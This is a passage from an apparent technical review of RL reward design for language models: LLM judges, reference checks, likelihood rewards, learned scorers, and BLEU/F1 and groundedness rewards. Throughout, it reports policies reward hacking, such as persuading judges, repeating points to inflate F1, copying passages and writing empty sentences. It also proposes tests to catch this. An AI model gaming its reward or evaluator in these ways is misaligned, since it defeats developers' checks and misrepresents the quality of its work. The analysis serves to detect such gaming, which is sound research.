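Zhou first tried instructing the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer when uncertain. After self-play, the judge's false positive rate was still 0.719. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted the policy's answer as correct only if the two matched. With this change, the false positive rate was 0.012. Both figures come from a set of 128 questions with about 90 wrong answers, so 0.012 corresponds to roughly one wrong answer accepted.

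Zhou attributes the difference to the order of steps, arguing that a judge tends to favour a candidate answer it has already read unless it writes its own answer first. This is plausible, but the acceptance rule also changed. In the first version the judge scored the candidate directly, while in the second the verdict depended on whether the two final answers matched. A run in which the judge wrote its own answer first and then scored the candidate directly would have separated the two changes.

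The result also held when the judge solved the questions without seeing the policy's answer. On the full test set, its false positive rate was about 0.01 before and after self-play, and it accepted 97% of correct answers.

A second bound explains why this works on arithmetic. If the judge solves a question independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake as the policy. Its false positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those questions:

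$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - \text{judge's accuracy}$$

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the questions as a judge, so the limit was 0.07. As the policy, the same model answered only about 20% correctly because of the restricted format. In real training, the judge is seldom so much better at the questions than the policy.

Answering the problem first helps weaker judges less. On the coding problems, it reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, since most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong.

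Cai and colleagues also told judges to determine their own answer first, but the benefit was modest: judges rejected wrong answers 13% more often than when they were given persuasive explanations without this instruction. The prompt restricted the judge's output to a letter for its verdict, so the judge never wrote down its own answer. The questions were also harder for these models, which answered 52% of them correctly on average. Either difference could account for the weaker result.

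When Zhou used the independent solution as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The change prevented reward hacking in this experiment, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

### Judging with and without the reference

A judge that writes its own answer and compares it with the policy's is in effect making its own reference. Zhou's result therefore suggests that a trusted reference should offer similar protection, even on questions the judge can't solve. For example, if the reference is 42 and the policy answers 41, the two differ regardless of the policy's explanation.

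This holds only if the judge compares the answer with the reference. Some judges overrule a reference that contradicts their memory, and some accept an empty answer even when given the correct reference. A persuasive explanation might make such failures more common, but none of the studies described here tests the same judge on persuasive wrong answers both with and without a reference. Yan and colleagues came closest when they removed the references from VerifyBench, but they used ordinary responses and did not vary the explanations.

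Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, gave small judges references and tested them on 64,824 answers. They tried to sway the judges with added instructions to be lenient, strict or otherwise biased. The lenient instruction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6% when the model gave quick verdicts. Under the same conditions, Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points across six such instructions.

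A reference therefore doesn't guarantee stable verdicts, although a capable judge with a reference can be very stable. These tests are only loosely comparable to persuasive answers, because a judge is supposed to follow its own instructions and a policy can't normally change them. Laddha and colleagues suspect that the lenient judge accepted more wrong answers, but the overall accuracy they report doesn't show whether it did.

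A reference probably helps less when the answer is long. Suppose the reference is "Stop the diuretic, give fluids slowly and recheck sodium in six hours." The policy's answer lists the same steps, but with the fluids given quickly, and includes a long argument that speed prevents harm. Two of the three instructions match, so the judge has to decide how serious the mismatch is, which the reference doesn't specify. An explanation can influence this decision even if the judge reads the reference carefully.

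A policy can also frame a wrong or incomplete answer as matching the reference. For example, it can present a wrong diagnosis as a more precise version of the reference diagnosis, or describe a missing step as implied. The judge can't settle these cases by checking whether the answer equals the reference, so it has to interpret an answer that already includes the policy's own interpretation.

A reference that contains only the final answer also leaves the reasoning unchecked. Some developers train on scores from process reward models, which grade each step of a solution, normally without a reference. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that rewording a correct solution barely changed these grades, as it should, but that the models often failed to detect deliberately corrupted logic. A policy trained on the grades reached nearly perfect scores while solving less than 4% of the problems. Checking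 its final answers against a reference would have exposed this failure, but that check would miss faulty steps that happen to end in the right answer.

A developer can run the missing experiment without any training, by having one judge grade the same wrong answers with and without explanations, and with and without the reference. If explanations raise acceptance from 58% to 70% without the reference and from 5% to 7% with it, the reference has reduced their effect from 12 percentage points to 2. Repeating the comparison on correct answers shows whether explanations make the judge more lenient in general or worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Results for short, long and partly correct answers should be reported separately, since the reference may protect against explanations better in some cases than in others.

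For short answers, a developer can avoid most of the problem by extracting the final answer and showing the judge only that and the reference, so the policy's explanation can't influence the grade. This doesn't work for a treatment plan or an essay, where the judge has to grade the reasoning too.

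## Tests of rewards based on answer likelihood or learned from demonstrations

Reference-likelihood rewards and scorers learned from expert demonstrations need different tests because they don't use a judge to decide whether an answer is correct. The main questions are whether a likelihood reward depends on the reasoning at all, and whether a learned scorer can detect kinds of mistakes that weren't in its training data.

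### Product or mean of the token probabilities

After the policy's reasoning, the model gives each of the reference's n tokens a probability $p_t$, which also depends on the question and the earlier reference tokens. VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues, multiplies these probabilities. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average them:

$$R_{\text{VeriFree}} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t, \qquad R_{\text{RLPR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_t$$

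Suppose the reference is "lowers blood potassium", with one token per word. The table uses invented probabilities.

| Conclusion of the reasoning | "lowers" | "blood" | "potassium" | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers blood potassium | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.812 | 0.933 |
| Reduces blood potassium | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.650 |
| Lowers or cuts blood sodium | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.048 | 0.517 |
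| Raises blood potassium | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.009 | 0.637 |

The synonym "reduces" cuts the product by 94%, which puts correct reasoning slightly below reasoning about the wrong mineral. It cuts the mean by only 30%, so the correct reasoning stays ahead. But the mean falls only slightly more for the opposite conclusion, which earns 0.637. As with word-overlap metrics, this problem grows with the length of the reference. In a 300-token reference, the mean drops by just 0.003 when one token's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.05.

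Yu and colleagues argue for using the mean of the token probabilities rather than their product by comparing (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) with (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The second set has five times the product but a mean only 2% higher. This difference alone wouldn't matter under GRPO, because if only one token's probability varies between rollouts, both rewards increase linearly with it and produce identical advantages. The advantages differ when several tokens' probabilities vary at once, which is normal for longer references.

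In their training runs, Qwen2.5-7B reached 55.4% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, when trained on the mean. When trained on the sequence likelihood, it reached 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. VeriFree's own procedure, which leaves out references longer than about seven tokens, reached 47.6%, so long references probably caused part of the failure.

### Agreement with human labels

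Yu and colleagues also compared the reward with human judgments. They sampled eight responses per question, had people mark them, and kept 50 mathematical and 50 general questions that had both correct and incorrect responses. They measured agreement using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one, counting ties as half.

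On the general questions, a rule-based checker had an AUC of 0.61. For a reward that only accepts or rejects, AUC equals (1 + J)/2, so the checker's J was 0.22. General-Verifier, the model that accepted "Thought process:" on most AIME problems, had an AUC of 0.69. The mean-probability reward did at least 20% better than General-Verifier, which means an AUC of at least 0.83 if the gain is relative, or at least about 0.89 if it is in percentage points. On mathematics, the checker and General-Verifier already scored 0.95 and 0.92, which left little room for improvement.

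The likelihood reward therefore ranked ordinary responses well, and its scores barely correlated with their length. But AUC doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, and the test contained no responses written to exploit the reward.

### One date, three spellings

Ranking responses to the same question also can't show how much the reward depends on the way the reference is written, because all the responses share one reference. Suppose the answer is a date. After correct reasoning, the policy would write "5 March 2024" with probability 0.80, "March 5, 2024" with probability 0.15 and "2024-03-05" with probability 0.01. The VeriFree reward for the same reasoning is 0.80, 0.15 or 0.01, depending on which format the dataset uses.

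GRPO cancels this difference if the difference scales the rewards of all rollouts equally. But if only some rollouts write the date in the dataset's style while reasoning, those rollouts get higher rewards and the policy learns the style. A developer can test for this by scoring the same reasoning against each acceptable way of writing the date.

*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this dependence by averaging the probabilities of several wordings of an answer. With equal weights, the date would earn 0.32 whichever spelling the dataset used. The system trains search agents without trusted answers and takes the wordings from the policy's own output, but a developer could apply the same averaging to trusted references.

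### Short and long references

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares the product, the mean and the logarithm of the product on short mathematical answers and on long texts. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH and on a set of proofs. Lower perplexity means that the model assigns a higher probability to the reference.

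| Training signal | MATH, most likely answer | MATH, sampled answer | Proofs, perplexity | Proofs, tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 17.1% | 10.8% | 3.62 | 474 |
| Exact match | 42.7% | 41.4% | – | – |
| Product | 44.2% | 41.4% | 3.62 | 470 |
| Mean | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 3.04 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning on references, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 3.04 | 5 |

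On short answers, all three likelihood rewards worked about as well as exact matching when the model gave its most likely answer. The log-probability reward did worse when the model sampled its answers, because it encourages the model to keep some probability on every plausible answer.

The model learned nothing on proofs when the reward was the product of token probabilities. At a perplexity of 3.62, a 100-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶, and differences between rewards that small produce almost no update. The training algorithm subtracted an average reward but, unlike GRPO, did not divide by the standard deviation, so these differences stayed tiny.

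The mean and the log-probability did lower the perplexity on proofs, but the policy almost stopped reasoning. The formula for the log-probability update shows how the reward can rise anyway. For question q, reasoning z and reference a\*, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log \pi(a^*|q,z)\,\nabla \log \pi(z|q) + \nabla \log \pi(a^*|q,z)\big]$$

The first term favours reasoning that makes the reference more likely. The second trains the model directly to write the reference, as ordinary fine-tuning does. The second term alone can raise the reward, and the trained policies ended up at the same perplexity as the fine-tuned model.

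Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried penalizing short reasoning and keeping the policy closer to the original model. Both changes preserved the reasoning but worsened the results. They note that other researchers, using a related reward and about ten times as much training, eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers, so the outcome may depend on computing power. Perplexity is almost the same quantity as the reward, so the figures don't measure whether the model's proofs were valid.

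### How a reward can bypass the reasoning

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *BOW* that a likelihood reward can carry no information about the reasoning. They train models to reason about the next word of a text, but their argument also applies to a question with a reference answer.

The policy writes its reasoning from the question alone. To a perfect scorer that already has the question, the reasoning therefore adds no information about the reference:

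$$P(a^*|q,z) = P(a^*|q)$$

The scorer then gives every piece of reasoning the same reward, c. Since the probabilities of all possible pieces of reasoning add up to 1, the expected update to the reasoning is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[c\,\nabla\log\pi(z|q)\big] = c\,\nabla\sum_z \pi(z|q) = c\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

In GRPO terms, all the rollouts earn the same reward, so they all have an advantage of zero.

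Real models are not perfect scorers. Written steps help them work out answers that they can't produce immediately, which is why Llama-3.2-3B solved about 43% of MATH problems with reasoning but only 14% after fine-tuning without it. The argument applies more strongly when a model is better at predicting the reference directly from the question, which is most likely when the question is easy or memorised, or the wording is predictable.

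Shen and colleagues show that rewards based only on the final answer have a related problem, since a policy can learn to answer correctly without using its own reasoning. They address this with a scorer that receives the reasoning but not the question, so any information it uses must appear in the reasoning. The policy could still take shortcuts by naming a few candidate words or wrapping its preferred answer in longer prose, so they added a penalty to discourage this.

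### Three probes for the reasoning

The bypass argument suggests three tests. Each keeps the question and reference but replaces the reasoning between them. The table uses the earlier question about cutting an 8-metre rope into five pieces, with 8/5 as the reference.

| Reasoning supplied | Expected reward | What a high reward suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | Well below the reward for a sound solution | The question alone makes the reference likely |
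| A sound solution to another question | About as low as with no reasoning | The length or layout of the reasoning earns reward |
| "Each piece is 8/5 metres long", without an argument | High if only the answer matters, lower if the steps should count | Stating the answer is enough |

The effect of deleting the reasoning is hard to interpret by itself. A policy that usually answers after several paragraphs may give the reference a low probability only because the format is unfamiliar. Deletion can also raise the probability, since Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that untrained models tended to give references a higher likelihood after shorter reasoning. Substituting reasoning from another question keeps the format the same. That question should have the same subject and type of answer, because a change of topic could also lower the reward.

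An answer given without an argument will usually score well, since the model only has to repeat it. This is harmless if the developer cares only about final answers, because the policy doesn't see the reference and has to find the answer itself. If the steps matter too, the developer should also test a faulty argument that ends in 8/5. Stating a wrong answer, such as 0.625, should always lower the reward.

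Yu and colleagues build the deletion test into their reward. From the reference's score with reasoning, they subtract r′, its score without reasoning, and limit the result to the range from 0 to 1. Removing this step lowered the policy's accuracy on TheoremQA from 55.4% to 52.7%. Under GRPO, the subtraction alone has no effect, because r′ is the same for every rollout to a question and cancels out when the group mean is subtracted. But the limit at 0 changes the training signal, because all reasoning that makes the reference less likely gets the same reward of 0. If every rollout to a question gets 0, the policy learns nothing from that question.

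Another test pairs correct reasoning with a wrong final answer. RLPR computes the reward from the reasoning but applies it to the whole response. A rollout that works out 8/5 and then writes 3 therefore gets full credit, and the update also makes the 3 more likely.

The developer should repeat these tests during training on questions outside the training set, because a policy that has memorized the training references will assign them a high likelihood with or without reasoning.

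### Scorers trained on corrupted demonstrations

The simplest way to learn a scorer from demonstrations is to label every expert solution good and every policy solution bad. This rewards the scorer for recognising the expert's style. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) instead labelled a policy solution good if its final answer agreed with the expert's, and bad otherwise. They also added corrupted expert solutions to the bad group, so that the expert's style appeared in both groups.

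For GSM8K, a program flipped arithmetic signs, changed numbers slightly, or swapped the final answer with an earlier number. For medical and other multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT-5.2 wrote plausible arguments for the wrong options. The scorer rated each token of the reasoning, and GRPO used the average rating as the reward.

A test with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K separated the effects of these changes. In reranking, the scorer chooses the best of several sampled solutions. The table shows the gain over choosing one at random.

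| Data used to train the scorer | Policy accuracy after training | Gain from reranking | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert solutions good, policy solutions bad | 31% | 4 points | 0.62 |
| Labels based on answer agreement | 56% | 8 points | 0.77 |
| With changed numbers | 58% | 10 points | 0.78 |
| With swapped final answers | 56% | 15 points | 0.84 |
| With flipped signs | 56% | 18 points | 0.85 |

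The corruptions made the scorer much better at ranking solutions, but hardly changed the policy it trained. Nearly all the improvement in training came from the answer-agreement labels. These labels compare final answers with the expert's, which is in effect an exact-match check against a reference, although Fanconi and colleagues describe their method as working without an external verifier.

They also compared the method with fine-tuning on the demonstrations, using three models and three datasets. The best of three versions of the scorer beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine model-dataset pairs, but a reward based on checking the final answer beat the scorer in all nine. In some runs, the learned reward rose without a lasting gain in accuracy.

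### A critic that trains alongside the policy

Cai and colleagues use a critic that compares expert answers with the policy's current answers, so it needs no artificial errors. One language model serves as both policy and critic. As the critic, it reasons before giving its verdict but doesn't see the policy's reasoning.

The critic earns 1 for identifying the expert and, in the best setting, 0.55 for a tie. Declaring a tie therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the critic's chance of being right is below 55%. A tie reward below 0.5 would be useless, since guessing between two answers succeeds half the time. Ties matter most when the policy's answers are as good as the expert's, because without them the critic would have to guess, and its guesses would give equally good rollouts different advantages. Training on a store of past answers also helps the critic keep recognising the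 policy's earlier mistakes.

| Task | Model | Answer checker | Critic | Likelihood reward | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (make 24 from four numbers) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.7% | 54.4% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| DeepMath (general mathematics) | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.2% | 57.5% | 49.3% | 44.2% |

The critic performed almost as well as the answer checker on Countdown, where the likelihood reward had almost no effect. Cai and colleagues suspect that the untrained model's probabilities carried too little information. Another possible reason is that a puzzle can have several valid solutions, while the reference gives only one.

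They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, and concluded that every part is essential. The evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. Removing the store of past answers lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4%, but removing ties lowered it only to 38.6%, and each figure has a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

The critic earns reward for identifying the expert's answer, even when the policy's answer is better. A policy that corrects an expert's mistake could therefore become easier to recognise and lose reward. A developer can test for this by giving the critic flawed expert answers paired with corrected versions. The critic changes throughout training, so the developer needs to repeat this test on several saved checkpoints of the critic.

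### Holding out a kind of error

A scorer trained on artificial errors may learn to recognise only those errors. Flipping the sign in "5 + 3 = 8" produces "5 − 3 = 8", which a scorer can reject without using the question. But the wrong answer 0.625 to the rope question comes from correctly dividing 5 by 8, so the scorer has to detect that the division is the wrong way round. Errors written by a language model carry a similar risk, since the scorer may learn to recognise that model's phrasing instead of its mistakes.

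Fanconi and colleagues tested whether their scorers could locate an error. They inserted one flipped sign or changed number into a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in the score. The best scorer found the error to within seven tokens in 86.1% of cases, 30 percentage points above chance. But the scorers had trained on the same kinds of error, so the result doesn't show that they would find other kinds.

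The reranking results are better evidence, because the sampled solutions contained the models' own mistakes. Reranking helped in 26 of 27 settings, and also in all 18 cases where the scorer was built on a different model from the one that wrote the solutions. But the scorers had also trained on naturally wrong policy solutions, so they may have learned to recognise natural mistakes from those rather than from the corruptions.

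A more direct test leaves one kind of error out of the scorer's training and then measures how well the scorer detects it. For each kind of error k, the developer trains one scorer on all the kinds and another on all except k, with the same number of examples. Both then score solutions with error k and correct solutions with harmless edits of the same size. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, the share of the detection ability that survives is

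$$\text{retained}_k = \frac{\text{AUC}_k^{\text{held out}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_k^{\text{all}} - 0.5}$$

If the scorer's AUC on flipped signs is 0.95 when it trains on all kinds of errors and 0.60 when flipped signs are held out, it retains 0.10 of its 0.45 margin above chance (0.50), or 22%. Most of the original margin then came from seeing flipped signs in training.

The held-out kind of error has to differ substantially from the kinds used in training. Changed numbers and swapped final answers both put a wrong number in the text, so training on one may prepare the scorer for the other. The developer also has to remove from the training data any policy solutions that contain the held-out error, or the scorer will still see examples of it. Zhao and colleagues' judge Master-RM passed a test of this kind in which lone punctuation marks were held out.

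A scorer that passes every test with artificial errors may still miss natural ones, such as a misread question or a missing case. The last test should therefore use mistakes that people found in solutions from a policy the scorer has never seen.

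## Training against text-similarity rewards

A similarity metric can fail on fixed probes and still work as a training reward. Under GRPO, scores that are all too high or too low do no harm if they rank the rollouts well. The policy also doesn't see the reference, so it rarely writes a near-copy of it. But on the probes, similarity metrics rewarded near-copies too much and correct paraphrases too little. Rewarding correct paraphrases too little causes trouble even when the policy writes no near-copies.

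### Four answers to one question

A policy trained with word-overlap F1 as the reward might write four answers for the drug sentence from the earlier examples: the near-copy that omits "not", the correct paraphrase, a partly right answer that scores 0.40, and an off-topic one that scores 0.05.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage among all four | Advantage without the near-copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy, dangerous | 0.957 | +1.61 | – |
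| Partly right | 0.40 | +0.07 | +1.40 |
| Correct paraphrase | 0.095 | −0.78 | −0.56 |
| Off topic | 0.05 | −0.90 | −0.85 |

With all four answers, the mean reward is 0.376 and the standard deviation is 0.362. The update strongly favours the dangerous near-copy and makes the correct paraphrase less likely. Without the near-copy, the mean falls to 0.182 and the standard deviation to 0.155. The update then mostly favours the partly right answer, but still makes the correct paraphrase less likely.

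Now put a second correct answer in the near-copy's place, one that happens to share more words with the reference and earns 0.60. The advantages become +1.39 for this answer, +0.50 for the partly right one, −0.85 for the paraphrase and −1.05 for the off-topic one. The two correct answers average +0.27 and the other two −0.27, so the update favours correctness on balance while discouraging one way of expressing it. In general, the average difference in advantage between correct and wrong answers is

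$$\frac{\bar r_{\text{correct}} - \bar r_{\text{wrong}}}{\sigma}$$

where the two means are taken within the group. This plays the same role as J/σ for a reward that only accepts or rejects. A crude metric can therefore train a policy if, within most groups, the correct answers share more words with the reference than the wrong ones do.

### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

The strongest evidence that this happens in practice comes from Chang and colleagues, who used BLEU to train models on general instructions. They first checked how often BLEU agrees with people, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. They had other language models write references for 889 of these prompts and counted how often the user preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score.

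With five references per prompt, BLEU agreed with users 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. For a 27-billion-parameter reward model, the paper gives 75.6% in one place and 77.6% in another. Choosing the longer answer reached 65.1%, so a good part of BLEU's agreement may come from length. BLEU's agreement also depended on the quality of the references, falling to 60.9% when they came from a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where equivalent answers can look quite different.

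The researchers drew 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from an existing dataset that included reference answers. People had written 45% of the references, and language models such as ChatGPT had written most of the rest. The base model answered every prompt, and the researchers kept the 5,000 prompts on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained the model with GRPO for one pass over these prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt and a limit of 512 tokens per answer. They used a smoothed version of BLEU so that an answer would not score zero just because it shared no four-word sequence with the reference.

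The table gives average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, which GPT-4.1 mini judged. The fine-tuned models trained directly on the references.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
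| Fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

The Llama model had first been fine-tuned for one round on the full set of prompts, because its base version could hardly handle instructions. Training with BLEU as the reward improved all three models, and on two of them it came within 1.5 points of the reward model or beat it. Random rewards did not produce comparable gains. Training on a single reference didn't noticeably hurt creative writing. On the creative tasks in one benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7 with BLEU and 67.2 with the reward model.

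The last row weakens the case for BLEU as a reward. With the same number of update steps, plain fine-tuning beat BLEU on both Qwen models and matched it on Llama. Much of the gain may therefore come from good references, which a developer can also use without reinforcement learning.

### Why hard prompts helped

In a smaller trial, Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on sets of 1,000 prompts chosen by difficulty or at random. The average benchmark score was 45.3 with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones, 38.8 with medium ones and 33.4 with the easiest. They report an improvement in every case, but the score with the easiest prompts is below the untrained model's 34.3.

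A likely reason is that the base model often fails completely on the hard prompts. When asked for newspaper headlines about bio-energy, for example, it wrote a programming exercise about fruit baskets. Even BLEU can score such an answer below a real attempt. On easy prompts, the rollouts already resemble the reference, and the remaining differences are more often in wording, which BLEU handles badly.

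The choice of references made a similar difference. References from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini led to scores of 42.4 and 42.9, but those from Gemini 2.5 Pro led to only 34.6, which was no real improvement. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, more than the policy could write. When answers are shorter than the reference in this way, BLEU's brevity penalty mostly rewards length. Against a 500-word reference, the penalty multiplies a 250-word answer's score by 0.37 and a 300-word answer's by 0.51, so 50 extra words of the same quality raise the reward by about 40%.

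Agreement with human preferences only weakly predicted which references would work well for training. Its correlation with the trained policy's score was 0.34 across the five models that supplied references, which is too small a sample to support a firm conclusion.

### Human preferences and factual accuracy

Because GPT-4.1 mini could have favoured the same superficial features as BLEU, the researchers also asked two people to compare answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. One annotator rated the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5% of 120 cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. These shares include ties, so the second annotator preferred the reward-model-trained answer outright in 47.5% of cases. Both annotators were co-authors, though they had not designed the task or seen any outputs beforehand. The results are compatible with equal quality,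 but there were too few comparisons to establish it.

The researchers measured factual accuracy with VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results. The table shows the share of claims that the search results supported.

| Question set | Fine-tuning | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 57.2% | 56.0% | 63.9% |
| LongFact | 82.6% | 81.6% | 84.9% |
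| AskHistorians | 48.4% | 45.0% | 49.4% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that training against BLEU leads to more factually grounded answers. They argue that the word sequences an answer shares with the reference often contain facts. When a user asked for the world population in 2000, the answer with the right figure, 6.1 billion, scored 0.18, and one with wrong figures scored 0.10. Both scores are far below a near-copy's score, which suggests that ordinary answers rarely come close to the reference's wording.

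The advantage is modest on two of the three sets, and VeriScore doesn't measure whether an answer addresses the question. The BLEU-trained model still made up facts. It gave a wrong birth date for Kane Tanaka, once the world's oldest person, and described her as alive in October 2023, after her death. Accuracy may have improved because accurate answers share more words with good references, even though BLEU can't detect a reversed fact.

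The trained models also picked up a habit that BLEU doesn't explain. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", which it had almost never done before. The word appears in fewer than 1% of the references, so it can't have earned much reward by matching them. The researchers suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency already present in Qwen. Comparing how often a new habit appears in the references and in the policy's answers is an easy way to check whether the metric is likely to have rewarded it.

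### When matching rewards quantity or repetition

Other similarity rewards gave the policy an easier way to score. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to compare two responses and criticise them. Part of the reward depended on how well the model's criticisms matched a human reviewer's. A language model extracted the points from both texts and matched them by meaning, but the reward still used precision, recall and F1, as word-overlap metrics do.

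Before training, recall (the share of the human's points that the model also made) gave the right verdict on 46 of 49 hand-labelled critiques, more than any other method tested. When recall was used as the reward, the policy learned to write far too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse as the reward rose. The 49 critiques were all ordinary ones, so the test couldn't show how much a policy would gain by listing every criticism it could generate.

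F1 also counts precision, which falls when a critique contains many irrelevant points. With longer training, however, the policy learned to repeat the same criticism. Suppose the human made two points and the model makes one matching point and one wrong one. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.5. If the model repeats the matching point and the scorer counts it twice, precision rises to 2/3 and F1 to 0.57. The reward required an F1 above 0.5, so this one repetition would have earned it.

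The researchers responded by telling the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. They describe both failures without giving figures. The F1 reward still raised their 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4% (calculated from the individual scores; the paper prints an average of 64.8%). The policy could earn this reward only if it also picked the better response, and removing that condition lowered accuracy to 62.8%.

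A similarity reward can also fail because it carries little information. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that reconstructs a text from a single internal vector, which another language model produced while reading that text. The researchers trained the model with DPO to prefer reconstructions that shared more names and numbers with the original. A separate judge scored how well the reconstructions preserved the content, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training barely changed these scores, which went from 0.254 to 0.249 for overall meaning and from 0.335 to 0.338 for details.

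The overlap rose only from 0.232 to 0.242, so the policy had hardly learned to raise the reward and was not gaming it. Texts without names or numbers also provided no training pairs. When the reward instead measured whether a reader could answer a question about the text's meaning, that score rose to 0.363, but the overlap fell to 0.201. As a small part of a combined reward, the overlap score helped preserve names and numbers, but the texts lost some of their overall meaning.

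### Copying from retrieved sources

A policy can easily write near-copies when it can see the text that the reward compares its answer with. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward is the share of sentences in the answer that a checking model judges to be supported by the passages. The copied text here comes from those passages, which are part of the prompt, rather than from a hidden reference answer.

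The researchers call a sentence copied if at least half of its words lie in verbatim matches of five or more words, and authored otherwise. Let ρ be the share of copied sentences, and let s_c and s_a be the shares of copied and authored sentences that the passages support. The reward is then

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Copied sentences are nearly always supported, so the reward R rises with the copied share ρ even if the model's own sentences get no better. In an existing dataset with human-marked errors, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of authored sentences contained an error. At these rates, increasing the copied share from 30% to 80% raises the reward from 0.91 to 0.96.

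Training had the effect the formula predicts. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions. A sentence counts as empty if the checker accepts it from the question alone. The last column shows how many of the known short answers appeared in the response, a measure that the reward never used.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Known answers found |
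|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Plain GRPO produced very short answers that were mostly copied text. A KL penalty on drift from the original model kept copying at its old level, but the policy refused more often and wrote more empty sentences. Pham and colleagues argue that a stronger penalty wouldn't solve this, because it would reduce the reward gain along with the shortcut. With a copy penalty just large enough to cancel the average benefit of copying, the policy declined almost two thirds of the questions.

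Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut under plain GRPO. It copied little and ended up producing sentences such as "A song was released." Its reward reached 99.8%, but its answers contained only 0.5% of the known short answers.

### Credit for each authored sentence

GRPO made the problem worse by giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Suppose two answers each contain two supported sentences in the model's own words, plus a third sentence that is copied in the first answer and unsupported in the second. The rewards are 1 and 2/3, so GRPO reinforces the copied sentence and discourages the second answer's two supported sentences.

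Pham and colleagues replaced this with authored-sentence credit (ASC). A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it itself, the question alone doesn't support it, and the passages do. The credit also increases with the checker's confidence. The algorithm then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group's answers. If the checker is certain about the four good sentences in the example, the advantages change as follows:

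| Sentence | GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, two supported in its own words | +1 | +0.71 |
| First answer, copied | +1 | −1.41 |
| Second answer, two supported in its own words | −1 | +0.71 |
| Second answer, unsupported | −1 | −1.41 |

The researchers tested four models on five question sets, three of which had played no part in training. For Qwen3.5-9B, the averages over the five sets were:

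| Training | Authored sentences unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

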